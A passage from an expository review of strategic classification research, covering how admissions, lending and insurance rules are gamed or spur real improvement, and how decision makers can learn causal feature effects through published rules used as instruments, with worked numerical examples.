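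*Missing information* is the loss that remains even under the best rule using the same features, because the hidden factor isn't one of them. *Transfer error* is the extra loss from learning the rule before people responded to it.

A rule that uses only causal features has no transfer error, and the information it misses cannot exceed the total uncertainty about the hidden factor. Less information is missed if the rule uses every feature, but the transfer error then has no upper limit. For instance, suppose a lender requires a predicted repayment probability close to 1. Some borrowers who reach that level by gaming the rule still default, and the penalty for each default grows without bound as the required probability approaches 1.

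Their simulations show the same imbalance. When the correlative feature was much easier to change than the causal one, the rule that used both did far worse than the causal rule. When the causal feature was easier to change, the rule that used both did only slightly better. So if an institution must train on old data and doesn't know how hard people will try to change their features, leaving out correlative features gives up a possible small gain to avoid a possible large loss. CSERM did well with correlative features under easier conditions, because it was given how hard each feature was to change and could be retrained on what people did.

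This guarantee has a gap, however. In Góis and colleagues' causal graph, the hidden factor affects the outcome and the correlative features but has no link to the causal ones. That puts it in the middle row of the table of students. For a college whose applicants' grades depend on family background, a rule trained on grades alone can have transfer error too. (The error-free rule does not have this problem, since everyone it accepts succeeds whatever their background.)

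Excluding a non-causal feature also gives less protection against gaming when people cannot change that feature. In one experiment with real credit data, Góis and colleagues used income as the causal feature and age as the correlative one. Their simulated borrowers could adjust both, but actual borrowers can't change their age, so gaming would weaken the correlation between age and the outcome much less than in the simulation.

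### If no one can say which features are causal

Shrivastava and colleagues do not divide features into causal and correlative ones, and in effect put every feature in the middle row of the table. They show that, with a single feature, the most accurate threshold then lies between the one that ignores responses and the stricter one that treats every response as gaming.

They recommend the stricter rule for an institution that cannot estimate success rates well enough to find this threshold. They prove that this rule makes no more errors than the best rule that ignores responses, even when people do improve. The proof relies on their assumption that responses never lower anyone's chance of success.

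Their method had the lowest error on four of five datasets. On US census data about income, its error was 6.4%, compared with 19.5% for a method that treats all responses as gaming and 40.6% for one that ignores responses. Of the 2,640 people who changed their features in response to their method, 2,310 improved. But the outcomes in these tests came from the assumed success rates, so the results show how much the method gains if the assumption holds but don't test the assumption.

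### Who pays for a stricter rule?

An accurate rule can still be a bad deal for the people it judges. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this by the *social burden*, the average cost that people with good outcomes would have to pay to be accepted:

burden = E[lowest cost of reaching an accepted position | good outcome].

Milli and colleagues assume that appearing more likely to succeed always takes more effort, and appearing less likely takes none. Every rule then works like a threshold on the probability of a good outcome. If nobody could respond, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5. When people do respond, a higher threshold can be more accurate, but Milli and colleagues prove that any accuracy gained this way increases the social burden. The college that raised its requirement from 100 books to 149 is an example.

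They argue that institutions should often settle for a threshold between the two extremes. A university might even stop asking for a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if it barely improves admissions decisions.

The burden may also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold therefore increased the burden more for creditworthy Black borrowers than for creditworthy white borrowers, at every cost per point the researchers tried. They used real scores and repayments but assumed the cost of raising a score.

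Góis and colleagues find that people can gain from a stricter rule. Their model differs from that of Milli and colleagues mainly in whether changing a feature can change the outcome. Milli and colleagues assume that it cannot, so a stricter rule only makes it harder for people to prove what was already true of them.

The worked example allows a comparison. Acceptance is again worth 0.5, and h is the harm to an agent whom the institution accepts wrongly.

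| | Most accurate rule if nobody responded | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Features used | Both | Causal only |
| Agents accepted | 87.25% | 75% |
| Agents accepted wrongly | 16.16% | 0% |
| Average cost of moving | about 0.055 | 0.0625 |
| Average benefit to agents | about 0.38 − 0.16h | 0.3125 |

Agents are better off under the rule that ignores their responses if h is zero, and under the causal rule once h exceeds about 0.43. Acceptance is worth 0.5, so when h is between about 0.43 and 0.5, agents on average do better under the causal rule, which is stricter, even though a wrongly accepted agent still gains a little from acceptance before costs.

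But the averages don't show the burden that concerned Milli and colleagues. Half of the agents who move up to 0 have the hidden advantage and would have had a good outcome anyway. They bear an average burden of 0.25 to be accepted, and their effort doesn't improve their outcomes. The causal rule avoids errors partly by requiring this effort from qualified people whose advantage the institution can't see.

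### Equal ability, unequal scores

Fairness provides a different argument for causal rules, one that does not depend on how accurate they are. Harris and colleagues start from the principle that similar people should get similar scores, and they count two people as similar if they have similar causal features and a similar ability to change them. With the subscript C meaning that only entries involving causal features count, they call a rule individually fair if, for any two people,

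|score − score′| ≤ ‖B_C − B′_C‖ + ‖(EEᵀ)_C − (E′E′ᵀ)_C‖.

They prove that publishing the causal coefficients θ*, assumed to have length 1, satisfies this. After a best response, a person's score is B·θ + θᵀEEᵀθ, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. If θ = θ*, every non-causal feature has zero weight, so differences in those features don't affect the comparison.

Under rules that also use the SAT, differences in access to test preparation affect admission scores. Suppose two students have an SAT score of 1200, school grades of 3.0, the same O and the same ability to raise their grades by studying, but only one can take a preparation course. Under the mixed rule (0.4, 0.3), both study equally and end up with the same college average, but the course raises the first student's SAT score by 40 points and their admission score by 0.16. If a private tutor makes each unit of preparation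 twice as effective, that student also does twice as much of it, and the gap in admission scores grows to 0.64. Under the grades-only rule, the two students have the same admission score.

Harris and colleagues use a more extreme example to show that the gap in scores can grow without limit. Half of the n features are causal. Two agents start with the same features and can change the causal ones equally well, but the first can raise each non-causal feature by √n per unit of effort, while the second cannot change them at all. If the rule gives every non-causal feature a weight of at least 1/√n, the agents' scores differ by at least n/2, although their true outcomes are identical. The gap grows partly because the example makes the first agent's advantage increase with n.

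The theorem also depends heavily on the definition, which bases similarity only on causal features and so leaves out O, for example. Two students with the same grades can get the same score and then do very differently at college because one has money worries.

A causal rule also doesn't give everyone the same reason to improve. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) studies groups that differ in how hard it is for them to improve and in what they know about the rule. In the admissions model, suppose studying is twice as hard for students from poor families. Under the grades-only rule, they study 0.25 units while other students study 0.5, so a rule that is fair by Harris and colleagues' definition widens the difference in grades. A college that wanted to limit the gap in effort to 0.1 would have to lower the weight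 on grades from 0.5 to 0.2, and its scores would then understate the value of better grades.

The three researchers computed this trade-off on the Adult dataset of US census records, using assumed costs and an assumed causal graph. They treated education, type of employer and occupation as the features worth improving. Equalizing incentives between more and less educated people reduced accuracy more persistently than equalizing them between age groups or countries of origin, because education is closely tied to the features the rule was meant to encourage.

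A causal rule can direct effort well only if people know what it rewards. In their work on diet and statins, Efthymiou and colleagues also model patients who are unsure how much each feature counts or how one feature affects another. These patients favour features they expect to matter more and are more certain about. A patient who knows exactly what a pill does to cholesterol but has only a vague idea of what a better diet would do may choose the pill, even if the rule gives diet its full causal weight.

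## How can one decision maker learn causal effects from people's responses?

A college that wants to reward what causes success must first identify those causes, and it may not be able to do so from its past records. It cannot order students to study more, but it can publish a rule that puts more weight on grades, see how much grades rise, and then see how the students do in college. Shavit and colleagues treat each published rule as an intervention, which avoids the hardness result of Miller and colleagues. The methods that follow assume that the college later learns how every applicant fared.

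### One round for each feature

Shavit and colleagues begin with a college that wants the best average outcome and caps the length of θ at 1. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Publish no rule, so that all weights are zero, and record the average outcome.
2. In each later round, publish a rule with a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and record the average outcome again.
3. Subtract the no-rule average from each of the later averages.
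4. Use the differences as weights, scaled so that the rule has length 1.

With d features, this takes d + 1 rounds. It works because students who face θ choose the effort Eᵀθ, so their features move by EEᵀθ and their average outcome rises by

θ·λ, where λ = EEᵀθ*.

Each single-feature rule measures one entry of λ, and the best rule of a given length points in the same direction as λ.

In the example of the college where a unit of study adds 50 SAT points as well as a grade point, suppose the college average is 2.70 without a rule. The average rises to 2.95 when the college rewards only the SAT and to 3.20 when it rewards only grades. From these gains of 0.25 and 0.50, the college arrives at the rule with half as much weight on the SAT as on grades, without knowing E or θ*.

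The decision maker also doesn't need to know how many causes are hidden. The car insurer would measure differences of 2, 0 and −1 for car ownership, minivans and motorcycle licences, and would arrive at the rule proportional to (2, 0, −1) without observing how defensively anyone drives. If only some people respond, all the differences shrink in the same proportion and the recommended direction stays the same. Family background doesn't bias the differences, because each round draws new students from the same population, so average background is the same in every round and cancels in the subtraction.

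The algorithm relies on the linear model and the quadratic cost of effort. It also needs enough people in each round to tell the differences from chance, and therefore some limit on how widely their features vary. The college can test the rules at the same time on separate groups of applicants, because the rules do not depend on earlier results. It can also keep its current rule and add each test weight to it, since the differences are the same under the linear model.

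### From the effect of a rule to the effect of a feature

Each entry of λ describes the effect of the college rewarding a feature, which can differ from the effect of the feature itself. In the example, the SAT's entry is 0.25 even though its causal coefficient is zero.

Shavit and colleagues have a separate method for estimating θ*. The college again starts without a rule, to learn how features vary when nobody is responding. It then rewards one feature at a time and records how all of them move, which gives it EEᵀ. A regression's estimates are least precise for whichever combination of features varies least in the data, so the college uses these measurements to compute the rule that would make that smallest variation as large as possible (variation here includes distance from zero as well as spread). It then publishes that rule and runs an ordinary regression on the results.

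The method requires the college to observe every cause of the outcome. If family background is unobserved, an ordinary regression still confuses its effect with that of the SAT. If the regression must also estimate a constant, the college would have to combine data from several rules to benefit, because a single rule moves every student by the same amount and the constant can absorb that shift.

### Published rules as an instrument

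Harris and colleagues deal with hidden background by treating the sequence of published rules as an instrument. An instrument has to change the features, and published rules do so if students know them and respond. Some institutions prefer to keep their rules secret, and *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people still try to adapt to secret rules. But they will change their features to suit their guess at the rule, so the features may depend very little on the actual weights.

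The college also has to make sure that its rule affects O only by changing the features. Publishing a higher weight on grades does not by itself help anyone at college. But if scholarships depended on the score, a new rule could relieve some students' money worries and so change O directly.

The rules must also be independent of the confounders, which is up to the college. This holds if the college draws the weights at random, and fails if the college lowers the SAT weight whenever it expects more applicants from poor families. (It also fails if the college sees results only for the students it selects, because the rule then affects whose background is in the data.)

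Another standard assumption is that the hidden influences add to the effect of the features, as O does in the admissions model. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists this additive noise alongside the usual conditions for an instrument.

### A calculation with two features

Suppose half the applicants come from well-off families, with a baseline SAT of 1300 and O = 1.6, and half come from poor families, with a baseline SAT of 1100 and O = 0.8. All have baseline school grades of 3.0, and a unit of study again adds 50 SAT points. The college publishes the mixed rule and two variations on it, each to a large group with the same mix of backgrounds.

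| Weights on SAT and grades | Average SAT | Average school grades | College average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3) | 1265 | 3.5 | 2.95 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 1290 | 3.6 | 3.00 |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 1275 | 3.7 | 3.05 |

Let s be the effect of 100 SAT points on the college average and g the effect of one grade point. Raising the SAT weight by 0.2 moved the SAT by 0.25 (in hundreds of points), grades by 0.1 and the college average by 0.05. Raising the grade weight by 0.2 moved them by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.10. So

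0.25s + 0.1g = 0.05

0.1s + 0.2g = 0.10,

and the solution is s = 0, g = 0.5, which are the true coefficients.

An ordinary regression on the same students again includes the effect of family background in the test's coefficient. It gives about 0.40 for 100 SAT points and 0.30 for a grade point. These are almost exactly the weights of the mixed rule, so a college that retrained this way would think its data had confirmed the rule.

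Harris and colleagues do the same calculation with regressions, a procedure known as *two-stage least squares*. In their version, students arrive one at a time and each may face a different rule:

1. Regress the features on the published weights. The slopes estimate Ω, the average of EEᵀ.
2. Regress the outcomes on the published weights. The slopes estimate λ = Ωθ*.
3. Compute the estimate of θ* as Ω⁻¹λ.

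A college that does this also gets the rule with the best outcomes, since λ gives that rule's direction. The method works even if students differ in how well they convert effort into features, because only the average matters. But Ω must be invertible, so people have to be able to change each feature separately. An insurer could not learn the effect of driving a minivan this way if no customer ever got one in response to its rule.

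To see why the confounding disappears, substitute the equation for Y into the estimate:

estimate = θ* + (Σθ(X − B̄)ᵀ)⁻¹ Σθ(O − Ō),

where B̄ and Ō are averages. The sum Σθ(O − Ō) takes the place of the ΣXO that biases ordinary regression. The college chose each θ without regard to the student's O, so positive and negative terms tend to cancel. They cancel only gradually, however, and *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression* (2023) points out that the estimate is not unbiased in a finite sample.

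If the college draws each weight independently with variance σ², Harris and colleagues prove that the error is, with high probability, at most of the order

√m / (σ²√T),

ignoring logarithms, where m is the number of features and T the number of rounds, with one student in each. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many students.

The estimates can also help a college that mainly wants accurate predictions. If all students have the same E, the slope of the expected squared error with respect to the weights is

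2(E[(Ŷ − Y)X] + E[Ŷ − Y]·EEᵀ(θ − θ*)),

where Ŷ is the predicted outcome, E[·] means an average and the other E is the effort conversion matrix. A college that ignores responses uses only the first term. In a simulation with one feature, Harris and colleagues found that leaving out the second could push the weight in the wrong direction. Shavit and colleagues have a search method for the same aim that does without θ*, but they prove that it works only if the rule fitted to people who aren't responding overestimates what responses will achieve.

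### The admissions test

Harris and colleagues also ran the instrument method on the simulated applicants from their 2022 experiment and averaged the results of 10 runs. Disadvantaged applicants started with an average SAT score of 800 and school grades of 1.8, compared with 1000 and 2.2 for advantaged applicants. They also had a lower average O (0.5 versus 1.5) and needed more effort to improve.

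Over 5,000 rounds, the instrument method's estimate of the effect of SAT scores on college GPA converged to the true value of zero. Ordinary regression's estimate stayed at about 0.05 GPA points per 100 SAT points. The instrument method's overall error shrank at about the predicted rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

The simulated students' score gains were plausible. Their SAT scores rose by an average of about 36 points in the disadvantaged group and 91 in the advantaged group, and Harris and colleagues cite a gain of 46 points for real students between a first and second attempt. But the SAT weight in the simulated rules had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, so in more than a third of the rounds a higher SAT score counted against the applicant. No college would publish such rules, and the college would have learned far less per student from rules that stayed close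 to a sensible one. The test shows that the method removes confounding when its assumptions hold, but it used simulated best responses, so it can't show whether real applicants would react predictably enough for the method to work.

### When people can change a hidden cause

The instrument fails if the rule also changes a cause that the decision maker can't see. Harris and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is θ*x + β*h, where x is visible, h is hidden and the two are always equal. Setting θ* = 1 and β* = 1 predicts the same outcomes as setting θ* = 2 and β* = 0, so the decision maker can't tell the two cases apart with any amount of data.

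The car insurer has this problem if it varies its weights on car ownership and motorcycle licences (ignoring minivans, which nobody changes). Each weight affects only its own visible feature, but both responses also change how defensively customers drive. The two-stage regression therefore estimates coefficients of 2 for ownership and −1 for the licence, when the true ones are 0 and 1.

Those numbers correctly predict what happens when the insurer rewards the features, even though they misstate the effects of the features themselves. So the insurer can still use them to reduce accidents. But it couldn't rely on them to predict, for example, what would happen if it gave its customers cars, since people who had not chosen to buy one might not drive any more carefully. *Causal inference via implied interventions* (2025) makes the general point that an instrument changes how people come to have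 a feature, not the feature itself. Without further assumptions, we can learn from the data only the effects of such changes.

A feature that looks like a single quantity may combine several, and its estimated effect can then depend on which of them people change. Suppose a grade average covers many subjects, but only mathematics matters for students' college results. If students respond to the rule by raising whichever grades are easiest to raise, the estimated effect of the average reflects that mix of subjects. A college that then paid for mathematics tutoring would get a larger effect than it expected. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) concludes that estimates for such combined variables can guide policy only under strong assumptions, roughly that every component has the same effect or that the components matter only through the total.

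### Learning by retraining

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, ask whether an institution could learn the causal coefficients without designing experiments. In their model, the institution runs least squares on each new batch of data and publishes the result. A bank might prefer this to basing its loans on one feature at a time.

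They assume that there are no confounders, so ordinary regression is not biased. But past records may not separate the effects of different features. Suppose each applicant in the records spent equal hours in the mathematics club and the science club, and only mathematics helps. Then any two weights with the right total fit the records equally well. If the college happens to reward only the science club, applicants spend more time there, their results do not improve, and the next regression moves the weight to mathematics.

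But retraining can get stuck. In this model, each additional unit of improvement in a feature takes the same effort, so people put all their effort into the feature that raises their score most per unit of effort. Suppose grades have a weight of 0.5 and the two clubs 0.2 each, and all three take equal effort to improve. Everyone works on their grades, hours in the two clubs stay equal, and every regression can return the same rule. Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by choosing, among rules that fit equally well, one that gets people to change a feature whose effect is still uncertain. For example, club weights of 1.0 and −0.6 also add up to 0.4, but they lead people to work on the first club instead of grades. They prove that repeated retraining then eventually recovers the true coefficients.

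The rule that breaks ties is still an experiment, though a less visible one. The whole approach depends on there being no confounding. In the calculation with two backgrounds, ordinary regression returned the mixed rule even though the college had varied its weights.

### Unknown graphs and changing rules

*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) extends the idea to features that affect one another. In its example of PhD admissions, mathematics courses improve research ability and GRE scores, and research ability leads to better recommendation letters. The university knows which variables are directly connected, but not which variable in each pair affects the other. It can work out the whole causal graph by rewarding one variable at a time and observing what changes. This takes n rounds for n variables. For a broader class of effort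 costs, it takes at most n(n − 1)/2 rounds, or 45 for ten variables.

But Yan and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes. They also assume that applicants already know the graph the university is trying to discover, since applicants choose their effort with all its downstream effects in mind.

*The Sample Complexity of Online Strategic Decision Making with Information Asymmetry* (Hu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) also uses the decision maker's own actions as instruments to deal with hidden causes, but it allows nonlinear effects and decisions whose consequences carry over to later rounds. In one example, shareholders repeatedly decide a chief executive's pay but cannot see how hard the executive works.

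Hu and colleagues' decision maker can also adjust its actions as results come in, whereas random weights are chosen without regard to them. Each action then depends on earlier data, so the usual proofs for independent samples no longer apply. Hu and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² samples are still enough to come within ε of the best policy, which matches the 1/√T rate. They also allow the decision maker to learn from one population and act on another, for example by experimenting in New York and applying the results in Los Angeles, but this takes extra data, and the amount depends on how hard the transfer is. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) studies the related case of people who change their features to qualify for a treatment.

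### What it costs to learn this way

All these methods require the institution to judge people by rules it does not believe are best. Under a rule that counts only the SAT, a student who has worked for good grades gets no credit for them. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get substantially worse while the institution is exploring. If the college tests its rules in parallel, applicants in the same year are randomly held to different standards. Harris and colleagues accept that random rules may seem unfair and suggest limiting the variation to what is acceptable in the setting.

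That limit means the college needs data from many students. In the calculation above, raising the grade weight by 0.2 changed the college average by 0.10, while individual averages under any one rule had a standard deviation of 0.4. Measuring the change with a standard error of 0.01 would take 3,200 students under each rule. If the college changed the weight by only 0.1, it would need 12,800 under each rule for the same relative precision.

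Delay is another obstacle. A college that used ten features and tried one rule a year would need eleven years of applicants, and would then have to wait for the outcomes of the last group. Shavit and colleagues think their methods are best suited to outcomes that arrive quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, rather than long-term professional success. The methods also need new people in every round. A borrower who learned to budget under last year's rule starts this year from a different baseline, which mixes the effects of the two rules.

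An institution can avoid new experiments if its past rules varied enough, because two-stage regression also works on historical data. But a college that has used the same weights for a decade has no instrument, and one that has changed them once has only one equation for two unknown effects. Small changes are especially limiting if effects are not linear. *Stratification-based Instrumental Variable Analysis Framework for Nonlinear Effect Analysis* (2025) explains that weak instruments cover only a narrow range of values, so a college might learn that slightly more test preparation is harmless but not what a lot more would do.

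The reason for a past change in the weights also matters. If the college reduced the SAT weight in the same year that local schools improved, the regression would attribute some of the schools' effect to the new rule. Setting weights at random avoids this problem, but few institutions are likely to have done so.

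## Does the best selection rule pick strong candidates or help candidates improve?

A college that turns some applicants away can raise its students' average results even if nobody improves. In the earlier example, students had equal grades, and their SAT scores differed only because of family background. If the college enrolls all of them, their college average is 2.7. If it enrolls only the half with the higher SAT scores, the average is 3.1. A college that admits everyone can raise its average only by changing what students do.

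### Two parts of one average

Vo and colleagues start with a single college that wants the best average outcome among the students it selects, all of whom enrol. They split that average into two parts:

E[Y | selected] = E[B·θ* + O | selected] + E[(Ea)·θ* | selected].

The first part is *base performance*, how well the selected students would have done without responding to the rule. The second is *improvement*, how much their response adds.

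Students in this model choose the effort a that maximises γX·θ − ½‖a‖², where γ is how much they care about their score. Their best response is a = γEᵀθ, which matches the earlier best response when γ = 1. Vo and colleagues also assume that all students have the same E, so everyone makes the same effort and the improvement is γθ·EEᵀθ* regardless of who is admitted.

Base performance is harder to write down, because it depends on how the features relate to students' hidden circumstances and on how many students the college takes. Vo and colleagues assume that it has the form α·θ + β. Each entry of α is the change in the selected students' base performance for each unit of weight on one feature, and β is a constant. The average outcome is then

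(α + γEEᵀθ*)·θ + β.

They cap the length of θ at 1, as Shavit and colleagues do. Under that cap, the average is highest when θ points the same way as the vector in brackets, so the best rule is

θ = (α + γEEᵀθ*) / ‖α + γEEᵀθ*‖.

If the college admitted everyone, α would be zero and only improvement would matter. The college can find the best rule without knowing α, E or θ*. It publishes various rules, records the average result of the students it selects under each, and regresses those averages on the rules' weights.

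### A compromise and a conflict

Suppose E is the identity matrix, γ is 1 and θ* is (0, 0.5), so that γEEᵀθ* = (0, 0.5). The rule that most improves candidates then puts all the weight on grades.

Let α be (0.3, 0). Putting weight on the SAT then selects students who would do well anyway, while putting weight on grades doesn't change the base performance of the students selected. Better grades do help at college, so this assumes that students who have them are a little worse off in other ways. Adding the two vectors gives (0.3, 0.5), which becomes a rule of about (0.51, 0.86) when scaled to length 1.

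Now let α be (0, −0.8), so that selecting on grades brings in students with worse prospects. This case is extreme because a grade point by itself adds half a point to the college average. Students with good grades would have to be much worse off in other respects, perhaps because the schools that grade most generously prepare their students worst. The sum is (0, −0.3), and the best rule is (0, −1).

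| α | Rule (SAT, grades) | Change in base performance | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| (0.3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| (0.3, 0) | (0.51, 0.86), the best | +0.15 | +0.43 | +0.58 |
| (0, −0.8) | (0, 1) | −0.80 | +0.50 | −0.30 |
| (0, −0.8) | (0, −1), the best | +0.80 | −0.50 | +0.30 |

In the last row, the college takes points off for good grades, so students let their grades fall. Their results get worse, but the college still benefits overall because it gains more from choosing different students than it loses from the worse results.

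The best rule can also favor improvement over picking strong candidates. If α were (0, −0.3), the sum would be (0, 0.2) and the best rule would be (0, 1). The college would reward grades even though this brought in weaker students, because the improvement would outweigh that loss.

How much the best rule favours picking strong candidates depends partly on γ. If applicants cared a tenth as much about their score, the compromise rule would become (0.99, 0.16), because there would be little improvement to encourage. The best rule also depends on how selective the college is. With normally distributed scores, the top half of applicants average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the top tenth about 1.75. If a college went from admitting half its applicants to admitting a tenth, α would therefore grow from (0.3, 0) to about (0.66, 0), and the best rule would shift to (0.80, 0.60).

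Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, with one measure that people can raise only by really improving. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) compares a pass mark with rules under which a higher level brings a higher chance of selection. A pass mark motivates only the people just below it. If a place is worth 0.5 and rising by d points takes effort worth ½d², everyone up to one point below the mark rises exactly to it and nobody else moves. Letting the chance of selection keep rising with a person's level would seem better, because people at the top would also have a reason to improve.

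Augias and Perez-Richet prove that the pass mark is nevertheless best if higher levels are increasingly rare in the range that matters. A rule that raises the chance of selection gradually rejects some people who have already improved and discourages others who would have worked to reach the pass mark. When there are fewer places than people, a pass mark is still best, but it is higher. But with only one measure, anyone who raises it becomes a stronger candidate, so an institution never has a reason to penalise improvement. The college in the last row of the table has a reason to do so because the features it uses also carry information about hidden circumstances.

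### A rule against discouraging improvement

Vo and colleagues trace the conflict to the fact that the college has one set of weights and two effects to control with it. They propose that a regulator require

cos(θ, EEᵀθ*) > 0,

which means that the angle between the published rule and the direction of greatest improvement must be less than 90 degrees. Since the average improvement is γθ·EEᵀθ*, this is the same as requiring it to be above zero. The compromise rule passes with a cosine of 0.86, and the rule that penalises grades fails with a cosine of −1.

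The requirement is easy to meet without doing much good. When α is (0, −0.8), the college could comply by giving grades a weight of 0.01, for an improvement of 0.005. It would have no reason to go further, because each additional unit of weight lowers its students' average by 0.3. A regulator who required an improvement of at least 0.25 would force the college to raise the weight to 0.5. The selected students' average would then be 0.45 lower than under the college's preferred rule.

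Enforcing either version means knowing EEᵀθ*, which is harder to estimate when the college sees results only for the students it selected.

A college could also stop relying on one rule both to pick strong candidates and to help candidates improve. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* mentions subsidies and advice to rejected applicants as ways to encourage improvement when gaming is easier than improving. That paper and *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) instead consider a series of decisions, in which people who pass move up to a more demanding level. Because what people do now affects their later prospects, they have a reason to improve that a one-off decision would not give them.

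### Is base performance really linear?

The formula for the best rule depends on base performance having the form α·θ + β. Base performance cannot have this form in general if the college ranks its applicants and takes a fixed share, such as the top half. All students make the same effort, so their order depends only on B·θ. Doubling every weight doubles B·θ for everyone, which doesn't change the order. The college therefore selects the same students, and their base performance is the same, even though α·θ has doubled. The linear form can be at most an approximation for rules close to one another.

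Vo and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that the cap on θ lets them consider an arbitrarily small region. But that region surrounds zero, where the approximation is worst. For example, the rules (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01) are almost the same point, yet they select opposite halves of the applicants.

This changes the result for the college that penalises grades. If it ranks applicants, it can publish (0, −0.01) instead of (0, −1). It then selects the same students and keeps the whole gain of 0.8, while the loss of improvement shrinks from 0.5 to 0.005. The rule that discourages students most is no longer the best one for the college. The new rule still fails the regulator's test, because the cosine is −1 whatever the length of the weight vector. The smaller weights reduce the loss only if students care about points, as the model assumes. Students who cared about getting a place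 would notice that the ranking is unchanged, and would have just as much reason to let their grades slip.

The compromise rule holds up better. Under it, improvement is positive and grows with the weights, so the college uses the full length of 1 and only has to choose a direction. Among rules of equal length, base performance is exactly linear if the baseline features are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and if average O changes linearly with them. Real SAT scores and grades are correlated, so the formula would be approximate for an actual college.

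In an appendix, Vo and colleagues plot base performance against the weights in their simulation and find that the relationship is not fully linear. They defend the formula by noting that its rule still gave better results than two alternatives, the causal rule and one from ordinary regression. They also tried passing the features through a logistic curve, which flattens at both ends as real performance does, and giving students different effort conversion matrices. The formula's rule generally performed worse with these changes, but no worse than the alternatives.

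That defence is fairly weak, because neither alternative was designed to maximise the average of the selected students. Vo and colleagues could have checked how close the formula comes to the true optimum by trying other rules, since with two features and a fixed length there is only one angle to vary.

### How many applicants lose out?

Vo and colleagues also worry about applicants who would have had a better chance under the causal rule θ*. They give an upper limit on how many lose much by the switch. Write θ′ for the college's best rule, and suppose that:

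- an applicant's chance depends on their own score and rises by at most L per point
- baseline features are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ
- θ* has a length of at most 1, and α lies along EEᵀθ* in such a way that θ′ also gives the most improvement.

Then the probability that an applicant's chance falls by more than M is at most

Φ(−(M/L + λ) / (σ‖θ′ − θ*‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ = γ(θ′ᵀEEᵀθ′ − θ*ᵀEEᵀθ*).

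The formula follows from the change in an applicant's score when the college switches from θ* to θ′, which is B·(θ′ − θ*) + λ. The first term varies between applicants, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖θ′ − θ*‖. The second is the extra points from responding to the new rule, which are the same for everyone because all applicants respond in the same way. An applicant's chance can fall by more than M only if their score falls by more than M/L.

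For the college where a unit of study also adds 50 SAT points, with γ = 1 and θ* = (0, 0.5), the rule with the most improvement is θ′ = (0.45, 0.89). The distance between the two rules is 0.60, and λ is 1.45 − 0.25 = 1.20. If σ = 1, L = 0.8 and M = 0.1, at most Φ(−2.22), or about 1.3%, of applicants would see their chance fall by more than ten percentage points.

Most of this reassurance comes from the 1.20 extra points that everybody gets, and these are worthless if the number of places is fixed. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic ranking*, point out that even if every applicant improves substantially, a college with limited capacity will not admit correspondingly more of them. In their model, where applicants compete by rank, applicants who make an effort end up with the same chances their original ranks would have given them.

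The difference is large in the example. If an applicant's chance of selection equals the share of applicants they outscore, which is how Vo and colleagues define ranking selection, the 1.20 points cancel out and only the order of applicants under each rule matters. (The value of 0.8 for L is about the steepest slope of such a selection rule here.) The correlation between applicants' scores under the two rules is 0.89, yet about 21% of applicants lose more than ten percentage points in their chance of selection, and another 21% gain as much.

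The last condition is also restrictive because it excludes the compromise case, in which α is (0.3, 0) and picking strong candidates pulls the rule away from helping candidates improve. The bound therefore does not cover the applicants with the most reason to worry about selection.

### The simulated college

Vo and colleagues tested the best rule on simulated advantaged and disadvantaged applicants based on those of Harris and colleagues, and reported the results in 2024. In each round:

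1. The college publishes its weights.
2. A thousand students respond, all with the same E. A unit of effort adds either 10 SAT points or one grade point.
3. The college admits the half with the highest scores.
4. The admitted students receive college averages. SAT scores have no effect on these, and the effect of a grade point is drawn from a distribution around 0.5.

The researchers estimated the best rule by regressing the admitted students' average on the weights. They scaled it to the same length as their estimate of the causal rule, because longer rules would produce more effort. They shortened the ordinary regression rule if it exceeded that length.

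| Rule | Average outcome of admitted students | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule from the formula | 2.530 | 0.006 |
| Ordinary regression | 2.511 | 0.006 |
| Causal rule | 2.511 | 0.006 |

The best rule outperforms the causal rule by 0.019 grade points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference if the estimates are independent. The simulation therefore supports the claim that the causal rule is not quite the best for a selective college. The difference is very small, though, compared with the 1.2-point gap between the two groups' expected college averages before any effort, so a college in this simulation would lose almost nothing by using the causal rule.

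The extra 0.019 should come from admitting more students from the advantaged background. Neither activity affects both features, so no rule of the same length as the causal rule can produce more improvement. The causal rule also ranks students by grades alone, so it already admits those with the highest baseline grades. Another rule can do better only by raising the average O, and O differs systematically only between the two backgrounds.

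### Is it unjust to depart from the causal rule?

Vo and colleagues say that the college's best rule "unjustly reduces" applicants' chances because it relies on incorrect predictions of their outcomes. Harris and colleagues also consider such rules unfair, because the rules favour people who can more easily change features that don't matter. The simulation provides some support for this complaint, since a disadvantaged student can lose a place to someone with lower grades because the SAT reflects family background.

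But θ* is not obviously the right standard for predictions, because a feature with no causal effect can still help predict how an applicant will do. A college that wants students who will do well can therefore have a legitimate reason to use the SAT, even if relying on family background is objectionable on other grounds.

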